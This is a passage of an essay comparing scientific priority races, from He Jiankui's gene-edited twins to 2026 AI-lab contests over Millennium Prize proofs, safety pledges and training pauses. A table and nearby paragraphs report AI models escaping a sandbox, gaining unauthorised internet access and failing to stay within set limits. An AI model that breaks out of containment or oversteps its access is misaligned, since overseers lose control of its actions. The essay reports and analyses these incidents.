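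He Jiankui might also have sincerely thought the experiment was right, as in the unilateralist's curse. "I believe families need this technology," he said in a video. He told the Hong Kong organisers that he had met the criteria in a February 2017 report from the US National Academies, which said that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions. *Human germline editing* says that on 14 February 2017, the day the academies released that report, experts forbade editing embryos for implantation. If scientists can read the same report as both permission and a ban, its rule is too vague to restrain them much.

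He Jiankui's secrecy makes it harder to believe that he made an honest mistake. In July 2017, a month after the first couples agreed to take part in his trial, he told a conference at Cold Spring Harbor that the field should go "slow and with caution" because one failure could destroy it, but he didn't mention the trial.

### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, gave Cohen a list of five dozen people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. They included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician.

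Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent more than half an hour in January 2018 telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had stopped it. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried to slow He down over several conversations. Neither knew that the trial had begun. In April, He told several people connected with his sequencing company that a woman was pregnant. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, objected that the experiment put a child's health at risk, and said he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Another, Bill Efcavitch, secretly hoped the experiment would fail.

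Greely (2019), a Stanford law professor who also signed the 2015 *Science* article, names seven academics who had hints or direct knowledge of He Jiankui's plan and said nothing publicly. All seven say they discouraged him. Greely finds their silence harder to judge than He Jiankui's guilt. They had no obvious place to report a foreign colleague, and Hurlbut told Cohen that people "weren't clear what to do". Denouncing someone for a plan he may have dropped is also awkward. Stanford cleared its three researchers after an inquiry whose details it did not release.

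The silence mattered because private disapproval was the only sanction that could have come in time, as it had for Berg in 1971, before he started his experiment. When Porteus objected, He Jiankui's team had already tried and failed to establish one pregnancy, and the pregnancy that produced the twins had probably not begun. If Porteus or anyone else had gone public that month, the twins might never have been conceived. Instead, He Jiankui received a series of private warnings that he could ignore without consequence.

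### The announcement, the refusals and the sentence

The twin girls were born in October 2018. He Jiankui first thought of announcing the birth around 20 November, just before the Hong Kong summit. At the request of Ferrell and the laboratory, Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, urged him to publish a paper first. He Jiankui then planned to release the paper together with an exclusive Associated Press story a month or two after the summit. That plan fell through on 26 November, when *MIT Technology Review* found his project in an online registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui put five videos on YouTube and let the Associated Press run its story. A third child was born later.

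No journal published his results. MIT Technology Review reported soon afterwards that his papers had been rejected. *The blind babymaker*, an article on Springer Nature's community site, argued that the work's ethical and scientific faults would probably keep it out of any peer-reviewed journal or preprint server. *The CRISPR Journal* had published an article by his team on the ethics of embryo editing, which it retracted in 2019. The article declared no competing financial interests, although by Nie's count he owned or held shares in at least seven gene companies.

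In this case, refusing the paper did not lead to its publication elsewhere. It also did little to keep He Jiankui from being known as the first, because more than a million people watched his Hong Kong talk online and newspapers around the world carried the story. He became famous without getting the recognition that Merton thought scientists wanted most. According to The Hastings Center's *He Jiankui*, an essay by Landon Getz, Graham Dellaire and Françoise Baylis, *Science* briefly considered naming the births among its breakthroughs of 2018 but dropped the idea after an outcry on social media. A drawback of refusal is that outsiders who want to know what happened to the children's DNA must rely on conference slides and leaked drafts.

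The other penalties were much harsher than anything the insulin researchers or Martin Cline had faced. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of the company he had founded. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two associates, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). The official charge, which *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* quotes from the Xinhua news agency, was that they had knowingly violated national regulations and ethical principles.

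In the waiting example, a penalty like that would stop almost any team. But a penalty deters only people who expect it, and He Jiankui had little reason to expect prison. A 2003 Chinese guideline barred fertility clinics from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but nobody had ever gone to prison for doing so. Cohen describes him as surprised by the criticism on the morning the news broke. Efcavitch had warned him about his career and thought he was much more likely to be "demonized" than "lionized", but He Jiankui evidently disagreed.

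The consequences are now much clearer to the next person who considers creating babies from edited embryos. Greely argues that scientists should not readmit He Jiankui soon, partly "to discourage would-be emulators". Exclusion might discourage a university scientist, but it matters less to someone who can work without a university.

### Objections to the story of a lone fame-seeker

Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". They released no documents, and Xinhua did not name them in its report. Many scientists abroad also called him a rogue, but the Harvard geneticist George Church told Cohen, "He had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue.'"

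Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian at Arizona State University and William Hurlbut's son, argues that the story of a rogue scientist suits the leaders of science because it spares them from asking what they contributed. He thinks the 2017 academies report failed to draw a clear line and so helped to produce the experiment. Nie makes a similar case against the Chinese state, which recruited He Jiankui through two talent programmes, funded his research and prized world firsts. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the births a "milestone accomplishment" on its website, then deleted the article. Getz, Dellaire and Baylis extend the criticism to science in general for rewarding only those who come first.

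Members of the academies' committee rejected the charge. Richard Hynes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it was "straining the facts" to claim that the report had licensed the experiment, since He Jiankui ignored its conditions. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who also signed the 2015 *Science* article, asked whether anyone could believe a call for a moratorium would have stopped him.

Charo is probably right about He Jiankui, who hid his trial from colleagues who would have objected. Hurlbut's complaint is more convincing about everyone else. If the report had said plainly that nobody should attempt a birth, the people who learned of the plan would have had a stronger case for exposing it, and the hospital committee might have hesitated. Seven people appear to have signed the committee's approval, though the hospital later said the signatures were probably forged.

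Institutions can't be the whole explanation either, because many Chinese scientists worked under the same pressures without doing what He Jiankui did. By late 2018, eight of the ten embryo-editing papers that MIT Technology Review could find came from China. None of the Chinese researchers its reporter met that October expected an edited baby soon. Junjiu Huang called the experiment a violation of Chinese law and medical ethics. A system that rewards being first may make each scientist only slightly more likely to break a rule, but with enough scientists, the chance that one does can still be large.

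Money doesn't fully explain He Jiankui's motives either. Nie estimated that his companies were worth billions of yuan, so the cash that universities paid for papers would have been trivial to him, and Ferrell doubted that wealth drove him. But in August 2018 He discussed a gene-editing clinic in China with a New York fertility doctor, and he had earlier looked for investors in "genetic medical tourism". Being first would have been good advertising for either venture.

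### Moratorium calls and embryo-editing companies since 2019

The Hong Kong organisers did not respond by asking for a ban, but in March 2019 a group that included some of the 2015 signatories called for a global moratorium on making gene-edited children, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Emmanuelle Charpentier, who developed CRISPR with Doudna, signed the call. Doudna didn't, because she thought the time for a moratorium had passed and wanted international requirements with consequences for anyone who broke them, according to Scientific American. A World Health Organization expert panel proposed a registry of gene-editing research that funders and journal editors would enforce, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. This would have turned the refusals of 2015 into a policy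 stated in advance.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine asked for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. The Alliance, whose executive committee had also approved the 2015 *Nature* commentary, represents companies that mostly treat ordinary body cells, so once again those calling for restraint had little to lose by it.

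By the end of 2025, the American start-ups Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive had said that they were working towards editing embryos to prevent disease, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos, but a company could look for a country with looser rules.

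Journals and colleagues have less power over these firms than they had over Huang. A company needs investors, customers and a government that will allow its work, but it can manage without a paper in *Nature*. During the proposed ten-year pause, a university laboratory could work on related questions, but a start-up would probably run out of money long before the pause ended. For the start-up, the moratorium is close to the permanent ban in the waiting example.

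The companies' public statements emphasize being first less than He Jiankui's protocol did. Preventive has said it wants to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe before anyone attempts a pregnancy. Manhattan Genomics was first called Manhattan Project, recalling the wartime race to build the atomic bomb, but its founder, Cathy Tie, talks mainly about preventing inherited disease. He Jiankui, who left prison in 2022, still presents himself as a pioneer. Public caution is weak evidence of restraint in this field, since He Jiankui urged caution while his own trial was under way. The companies' caution may still be sincere, and they have good commercial reasons to fear harming a child.

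The technical case for waiting remains strong. Dieter Egli and colleagues reported in a preprint that a newer editing method damaged embryos' chromosomes less but still made unwanted changes elsewhere in the DNA, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Off Target*. A review in *Protein & Cell*, announced in July 2026 by HEP Journals' *Human embryo editing* (2026), calls for better accuracy, rigorous safety assessments and internationally accepted standards before the field advances. Tie published an opinion piece in *Trends in Genetics* at the end of September 2026. By October the subject was "once again under intense scrutiny", Rebecca Roberts wrote in *The Scientist*.

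## First claims and safety promises at AI laboratories

AI companies can announce results on their own websites as soon as they have them, so journal editors cannot block them the way they blocked He Jiankui's papers. In mathematics, the companies compete for priority much as scientists do. They also compete to build the most capable AI models, to win customers and investors as well as prestige. Some have promised to pause if a model becomes too dangerous. Most of the evidence about both kinds of race comes from company statements and press reports, and no court seems to have examined anyone's notebooks, as one did in the insulin case.

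### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six hard problems. In July 2025 AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Only 67 of the 630 students did as well, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google had entered officially, so the IMO's markers graded its answers. OpenAI had not entered, and had three former medallists grade its model's answers. OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, and Google followed on 21 July.

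Accounts differ on what the organisers had asked. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO's board had asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the IMO had approached his company only about a separate contest in formal mathematical language, which it declined. Before announcing, OpenAI spoke to one board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and it did. According to Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, the companies working with the IMO met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July.

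All three accounts could be true. OpenAI was not at the meeting, so it may not have known about the later date, although someone involved told Samin the company could have taken part if it had asked. If the agreed date was 28 July, Google announced a week early. Hassabis said the organisers had given permission, and nobody involved seems to have said whether OpenAI's announcement prompted them to give it.

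OpenAI therefore broke no promise that it is known to have made. But when a request binds only the companies that cooperate, a company can gain an advantage by not cooperating. The 2015 calls for restraint in embryo editing had the same weakness, since the leading Chinese teams had not signed them. Google announced its result two days after OpenAI, with an official certificate. The stakes were mostly prestige, since neither company planned to release its model soon.

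### A rumour and a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, in theory, reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

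Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had spent about a year on related equations. They built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had used to produce blow-ups with an outside force. They also used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster calls their work a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved.

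The table gives the sequence of events. Buckmaster gave the August dates, except the 28th, and OpenAI gave the dates of its own work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up, with a smooth outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity |
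| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its new model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI, who asks for details and offers computing power |
| 5 September | OpenAI's system produces a Navier–Stokes proof, 88 hours after starting |
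| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and speaks to Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes the proof; Buckmaster and Alpöge have by then released their own results |
| 11 September | 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, warn about competition between AI companies |

OpenAI's system ran many copies of its model, called agents, which worked in parallel and exchanged messages. Nearly 100 of them first found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 produced the proof.

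The rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, which is not one of the Millennium problems. OpenAI had joined the race overestimating its rival's lead, much as structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey overestimated their chance of losing a race. In Hill and Stein's model, a strong rival makes a project less attractive to start, but OpenAI started because it believed that somebody else had already succeeded. A rumoured solution suggests that a problem is within reach, which is useful to know when hardly anyone knows which problems the latest models can solve. The rumour also gave OpenAI a competitor to match. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

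OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost millions of dollars. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's real costs may be quite different, but few university mathematicians could spend even a small part of these sums because of a rumour.

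The race also affected the quality of the slower team's papers. Buckmaster wrote that he and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making the machine-generated proofs readable, but published early because of what he called outside pressure. He apologised for the result and described the Euler paper as slop. He had an interest in showing that OpenAI had hurt him, but authors rarely volunteer that their own paper is bad. His account is unusually direct testimony that a rival made a team publish worse work, as Hill and Stein's model predicts.

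### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI says it approached the pair on 6 September, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered to release the results at the same time and to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. The researcher Sébastien Bubeck made the approach. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes part of his first message to Alpöge: "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan."

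Buckmaster says he received two proposals during the calls that followed. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found it. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Buckmaster declined both proposals and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result that way. By his account, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

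Bubeck acknowledges saying that matters would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He says he was talking about a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he never tried to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He also says the pair had admitted using Anthropic's internal models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He apologised for the career remark, which he called an "extremely poor choice of words", and said he had retracted it on the spot. Altman wrote that Bubeck and his colleagues had acted with integrity and generosity.

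The two accounts agree that OpenAI approached the pair before it published, that it was willing to let them publish first, and that Alpöge's employer became an obstacle. They disagree about which paper he was to be left off, and nobody outside the calls can settle that. The published message supports Bubeck's claim that he began by offering credit. It also contains the claim that the model had needed "very little human input", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later description of how its staff moved agents between problems and passed the best ideas from group to group.

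The offer resembles the simultaneous publication that rival teams in other fields have sometimes arranged, but it came after OpenAI had finished. It could give Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were quietly trying to solve Navier–Stokes, a share of the credit but not the chance to solve it first. On 3 September, by Buckmaster's account, the OpenAI mathematician who answered his email had asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. By then, OpenAI's agents had been running for about two days. The reply that Buckmaster published doesn't mention them, though its writer may not have known about them.

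### Whether OpenAI used the pair's drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and says he got no answer, but he has not accused the company of doing so. OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that it had accessed no specific user data, but that it could not entirely rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Two days later it said an investigation had found that the pair's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the result.

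Those two months include the August breakthroughs but not the whole year of work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the material behind its investigation or the agents' full logs, so the denial rests on the company's word.

Buckmaster was suspicious partly because OpenAI had proved a blow-up with an outside force, the route he and Alpöge had chosen, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. OpenAI's explanation is that it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Later scrutiny has also weakened his inference. According to *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, an October article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, experts told *Scientific American* that the proof increasingly appears not to follow the route that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa opened. One of them, Gonzalo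 Cao-Labora, thought the resemblance might be superficial and suggested that OpenAI had hurried to publish before it understood the proof.

OpenAI has admitted that a rumour about the pair's work set off its own effort, though the public evidence doesn't show that it used their drafts. The rumour's role alone may change how mathematicians behave. The Week's *Proof* quotes the columnist Zeynep Tufekci asking why mathematicians would present early work if an AI company can "steal the thunder". Structural biologists became secretive for much the same reason.

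### The Fields medallists and the mismatched proof

The 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, accepted in their declaration that AI may help people understand mathematics. They objected that races between companies reward quick announcements over readable arguments, proper attribution and careful review. In June the International Mathematical Union had endorsed a similar statement, the Leiden Declaration. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers criticised the company. None of this seems to have done OpenAI much harm. Early in October it posted several hundred more mathematical results online, which mathematicians said would take years to digest.

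The Clay Institute's prize rule might have slowed the race. According to TVP World, the institute will consider paying only after a solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet, survived at least two years of scrutiny and won broad acceptance. But OpenAI said that it would not claim the prize, so the rule gave it no reason to wait.

The medallists' worry about careful review soon looked justified. OpenAI had published its proof both as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. A Lean check guarantees that the code proves the theorem stated in it, but not that the paper contains the same proof, because an AI system translated one into the other. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026), a preprint posted on 6 October, showed that the paper and the code do not correspond. It also argued that no computer procedure can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, so nobody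 can assume that such a translation is faithful.

Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, which Hansen's team had noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. OpenAI published three days after its agents found the proof, so haste could plausibly explain why it missed the mismatch. By the time it published, OpenAI had learned that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem but not Navier–Stokes, which they were also trying to solve.

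### A claim without its proof

OpenAI's next Millennium claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To win the prize, a solver must prove that the theory exists as a sound mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that it had proved existence.

This time OpenAI delayed its release. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes the company as saying that its models produced the proof on 9 September and that it postponed the release until the Lean version was complete on 16 October. It gave the length and complexity of the work as its reasons. Alpöge and a colleague, Ethan Sussman, were meanwhile posting their own work on the same problem, so OpenAI held back a finished result for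 more than five weeks while it had a known rival. The criticism in September may have made it more careful, but nobody has shown that.

OpenAI announced the result without publishing the 1,147-page proof. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication. On 10 November the committee released the Lean code, about a million lines long, and said it was satisfied. It withheld the written proof, which its members said they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

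The committee released everything on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defended the delay in their statement that day, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Their checks had found that the theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's text did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. They still favoured a short, fixed delay for such material, but decided that the group applying a policy should not also set it, and that physicists should discuss the question openly first.

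*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the Columbia blog, argues that the official problem statement excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced unless the solver also proves further properties, such as the mass gap. In Mint, Edward Witten, who helped write that statement, called the result a "very important milestone" but predicted that a proof of the mass gap was a long way off. A proof can be a milestone without meeting the prize's conditions, so his praise does not answer the objection.

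Of the critic's complaints, the one about timing bears most on priority. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* argues that a month of secrecy left OpenAI's claims unchallenged in the press while nobody could examine them. Scientists normally have to disclose a finding to get credit for it, but OpenAI received much of the public credit on 26 October and supplied the proof 30 days later. The 2011 plan for the bird flu papers would also have published the claims without the details, but its purpose was to keep the details from people who might misuse them.

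### Prestige, revenue and mathematics

OpenAI seems to have wanted something other than the recognition Merton described. It turned down the chance of $1 million and was willing to let Buckmaster and Alpöge have the academic honours. It said its purpose was to report how much its models had improved, which a company can do whoever signs the paper, as long as newspapers credit its model with finding the proof.

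Such prestige may later bring in money. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report (Huamani and Chan, 2026), described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, and the Columbia blog suggested that OpenAI's announcements were meant to help its own offering. But the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was not on sale, and no published evidence links the mathematical results to customers or investors. Direct revenue therefore poorly explains the race in mathematics, though hopes of future revenue can't be ruled out. The researchers may also have wanted to solve a famous problem for the same reasons as anyone else.

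A company that delays a new AI model can lose sales as well as prestige, because customers can buy a rival's model in the meantime.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will require as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, it pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge to avoid falling behind, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so.

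Anthropic's new terms follow the same reasoning as the waiting example, since a company with a large lead can pause and still expect to finish first. Anthropic therefore kept its promise for the situation in which it is easiest to keep. This limits the promise's value, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the leader is most tempted to cut its precautions when a rival is close behind.

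The defence of exit clauses in safety promises is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one without making the world any safer. This argument is stronger for a company than for a university laboratory, whose staff still draw their salaries after they lose a race. But it has the same weakness as the argument from multiple discoveries, because it assumes that the rival will do the same thing just as soon. If several companies have exit clauses, a single careless release can also loosen the rules at all of them.

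Anthropic delayed a release at least once before it had any such policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some months before Claude went on sale, so the delay may have kept Anthropic from being first in a very large market. Amodei was describing his own company's good conduct some years later, and he did not say what an earlier release would have earned.

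### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or postponed work several times in 2026. In the best-documented cases a company acted alone, with no agreement binding its rivals.

| Company and date | What it stopped | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of its most advanced models | It was training a new model by 28 August | An unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment |
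| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it |
| Anthropic, November | Main training run of its next model | At least six weeks | More time to improve security and alignment |

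Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the August pause on the 18th. Ten days later, OpenAI began training a new model, which it set to work on the Millennium problems on 1 September. OpenAI had just slowed down for safety, but within a fortnight it was running about 10,000 copies of its newest model after hearing a rumour about a competitor. OpenAI says that it kept the same monitoring and isolation as in its other evaluations, and the mathematics itself endangered nobody. Still, the episode suggests that a pause in training does little to reduce the wish to be first.

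The September pause began after a model exploited a configuration error. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying training and internal use restarted on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report.

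For three weeks the public did not know that the pause was over, so a competitor that wanted to wait as long as OpenAI did would have had to ask OpenAI whether it had ended. The figure for the length of the pause also comes from OpenAI. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

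OpenAI paused after incidents in which its own models had slipped out of control, so keeping its promises was also in its interest. An escaped model could bring lawsuits, new laws and angry customers, and even a company that cared only about money would have been reckless to keep training it. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop for days or weeks after a visible failure, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it. OpenAI said that the September pause hurt it competitively, but no estimate of the harm seems to have been published.

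The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product it had planned to sell. Shelving it probably cost the company more revenue than an 11-day break in training. The evidence is again a press account of internal tests that outsiders have not seen.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people. They feared that AI systems could soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

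The employees have experienced the pressure themselves, so their testimony is worth more than an outsider's guess. It is still an opinion, though, and it excuses their employers. The employees didn't promise to stop work themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

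On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development. Altman agreed publicly, four days after OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes proof. Huamani and Chan note that each company could have slowed its own work at any time, and they list the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. OpenAI did say that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work.

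On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. In the terms of the waiting example, the leaders had told one another that they would prefer to slow down, a step the 1974 and 2012 pauses also needed. But the biologists had named the experiments they would pause, while the AI companies had not agreed on what to stop, for how long, or how anyone would know whether the others had stopped.

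If rival companies agree to pause together, regulators might treat the agreement as a cartel, a legal problem that Paul Berg's committee did not face. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a pause would be legal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training run of its next model from November to January, or later if its security had not improved enough by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety work and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

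Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei described this as a first step towards slowing the process in which AI systems help build their successors.

This is a better test of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because no recent public failure had forced Anthropic to act. The sacrifice is hard to measure, however. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, so it could afford to wait. Its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but that doesn't mean investors welcomed the delay, because a stockbroker recommended the shares and the company joined a major stock index on the same day. A company can also gain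 prestige for its caution at once but bear the financial cost a year or more later. Yahoo Finance, as summarised by UA.News, thought a delay beyond January might affect Anthropic's business in the second half of 2027.

Some critics doubt that slowing down is a sacrifice. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slower race would suit the laboratories and reassure their investors, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would hamper its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and the public is wary. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, and his company would lose orders if one happened. These arguments identify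 who stands to gain but do not establish why Amodei acted.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. They want to limit how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit only as safeguards improve. They also want common standards, so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a guide to a model's intelligence. Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Until they agree on a measure, a company could not easily tell whether a rival had crossed the limit.

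By then Amodei had concluded that voluntary action was not enough and that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed mandatory audits, independent assessors working inside the companies, and a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Altman and Brockman did not say what role the government should play or what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

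## Journal protection for scooped papers and dated preprints

Dario Amodei's answer to the race between AI companies was a law that would bind all of them. Some biology journals have tried a gentler remedy for university scientists by reducing the penalty for publishing second. They offer scoop protection, a promise not to reject a paper because a similar one has just appeared.

### What the journals promise

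In January 2018, the *PLOS Biology* editorial *The importance of being second* announced a policy giving a scooped team six months to submit its own paper, counted from the day the rival's paper appeared in a journal or as a preprint. The editors argued mainly that when two teams independently find the same thing, each makes the other's result more believable, and nobody has to pay for a replication study afterwards. They hoped authors would use the six months to support the rival's result fully and perhaps extend it.

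In April 2020 the publisher, PLOS, announced that all its journals had adopted the policy. Until recently, most of its selective journals had protected papers only from the day of submission, according to PLOS's *The importance of being second*, a blog post with the same title as the editorial. (*PLOS ONE*, its largest journal, had never judged papers on novelty.) The post said the race to be first tempted laboratories to cut corners, and PLOS hoped the extra time would let them run all the proper controls.

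Under PLOS Biology's guide for editors, a scooped paper's findings should be "equally or more rigorous" than those already published. This condition is sensible because it gives a scooped team a reason to spend the six months on better work instead of hurrying out a copy.

EMBO Press, which publishes the journals of the European Molecular Biology Organization, starts the protection earlier. The Publication Plan's *Preprints support from EMBO and big biology* (2016) reports that the publisher's protection runs from the day researchers post a preprint, provided they submit the paper within four months.

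Review Commons, a service that arranges peer review before authors choose a journal, uses the same four-month rule. In 2021 it announced that 17 affiliated journals would apply the rule, and that from August authors would have to post a preprint before sending a reviewed paper to any of them. By late 2023 the number of journals had grown to 27, according to the German science news service idw. Since July 2023 Review Commons has reviewed only papers with a public preprint.

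### A rival publishes on 1 January

Suppose a rival team publishes in a journal on 1 January without ever posting a preprint. The table shows whether each rule would require a journal to disregard the rival's paper when it judges the scooped team's submission.

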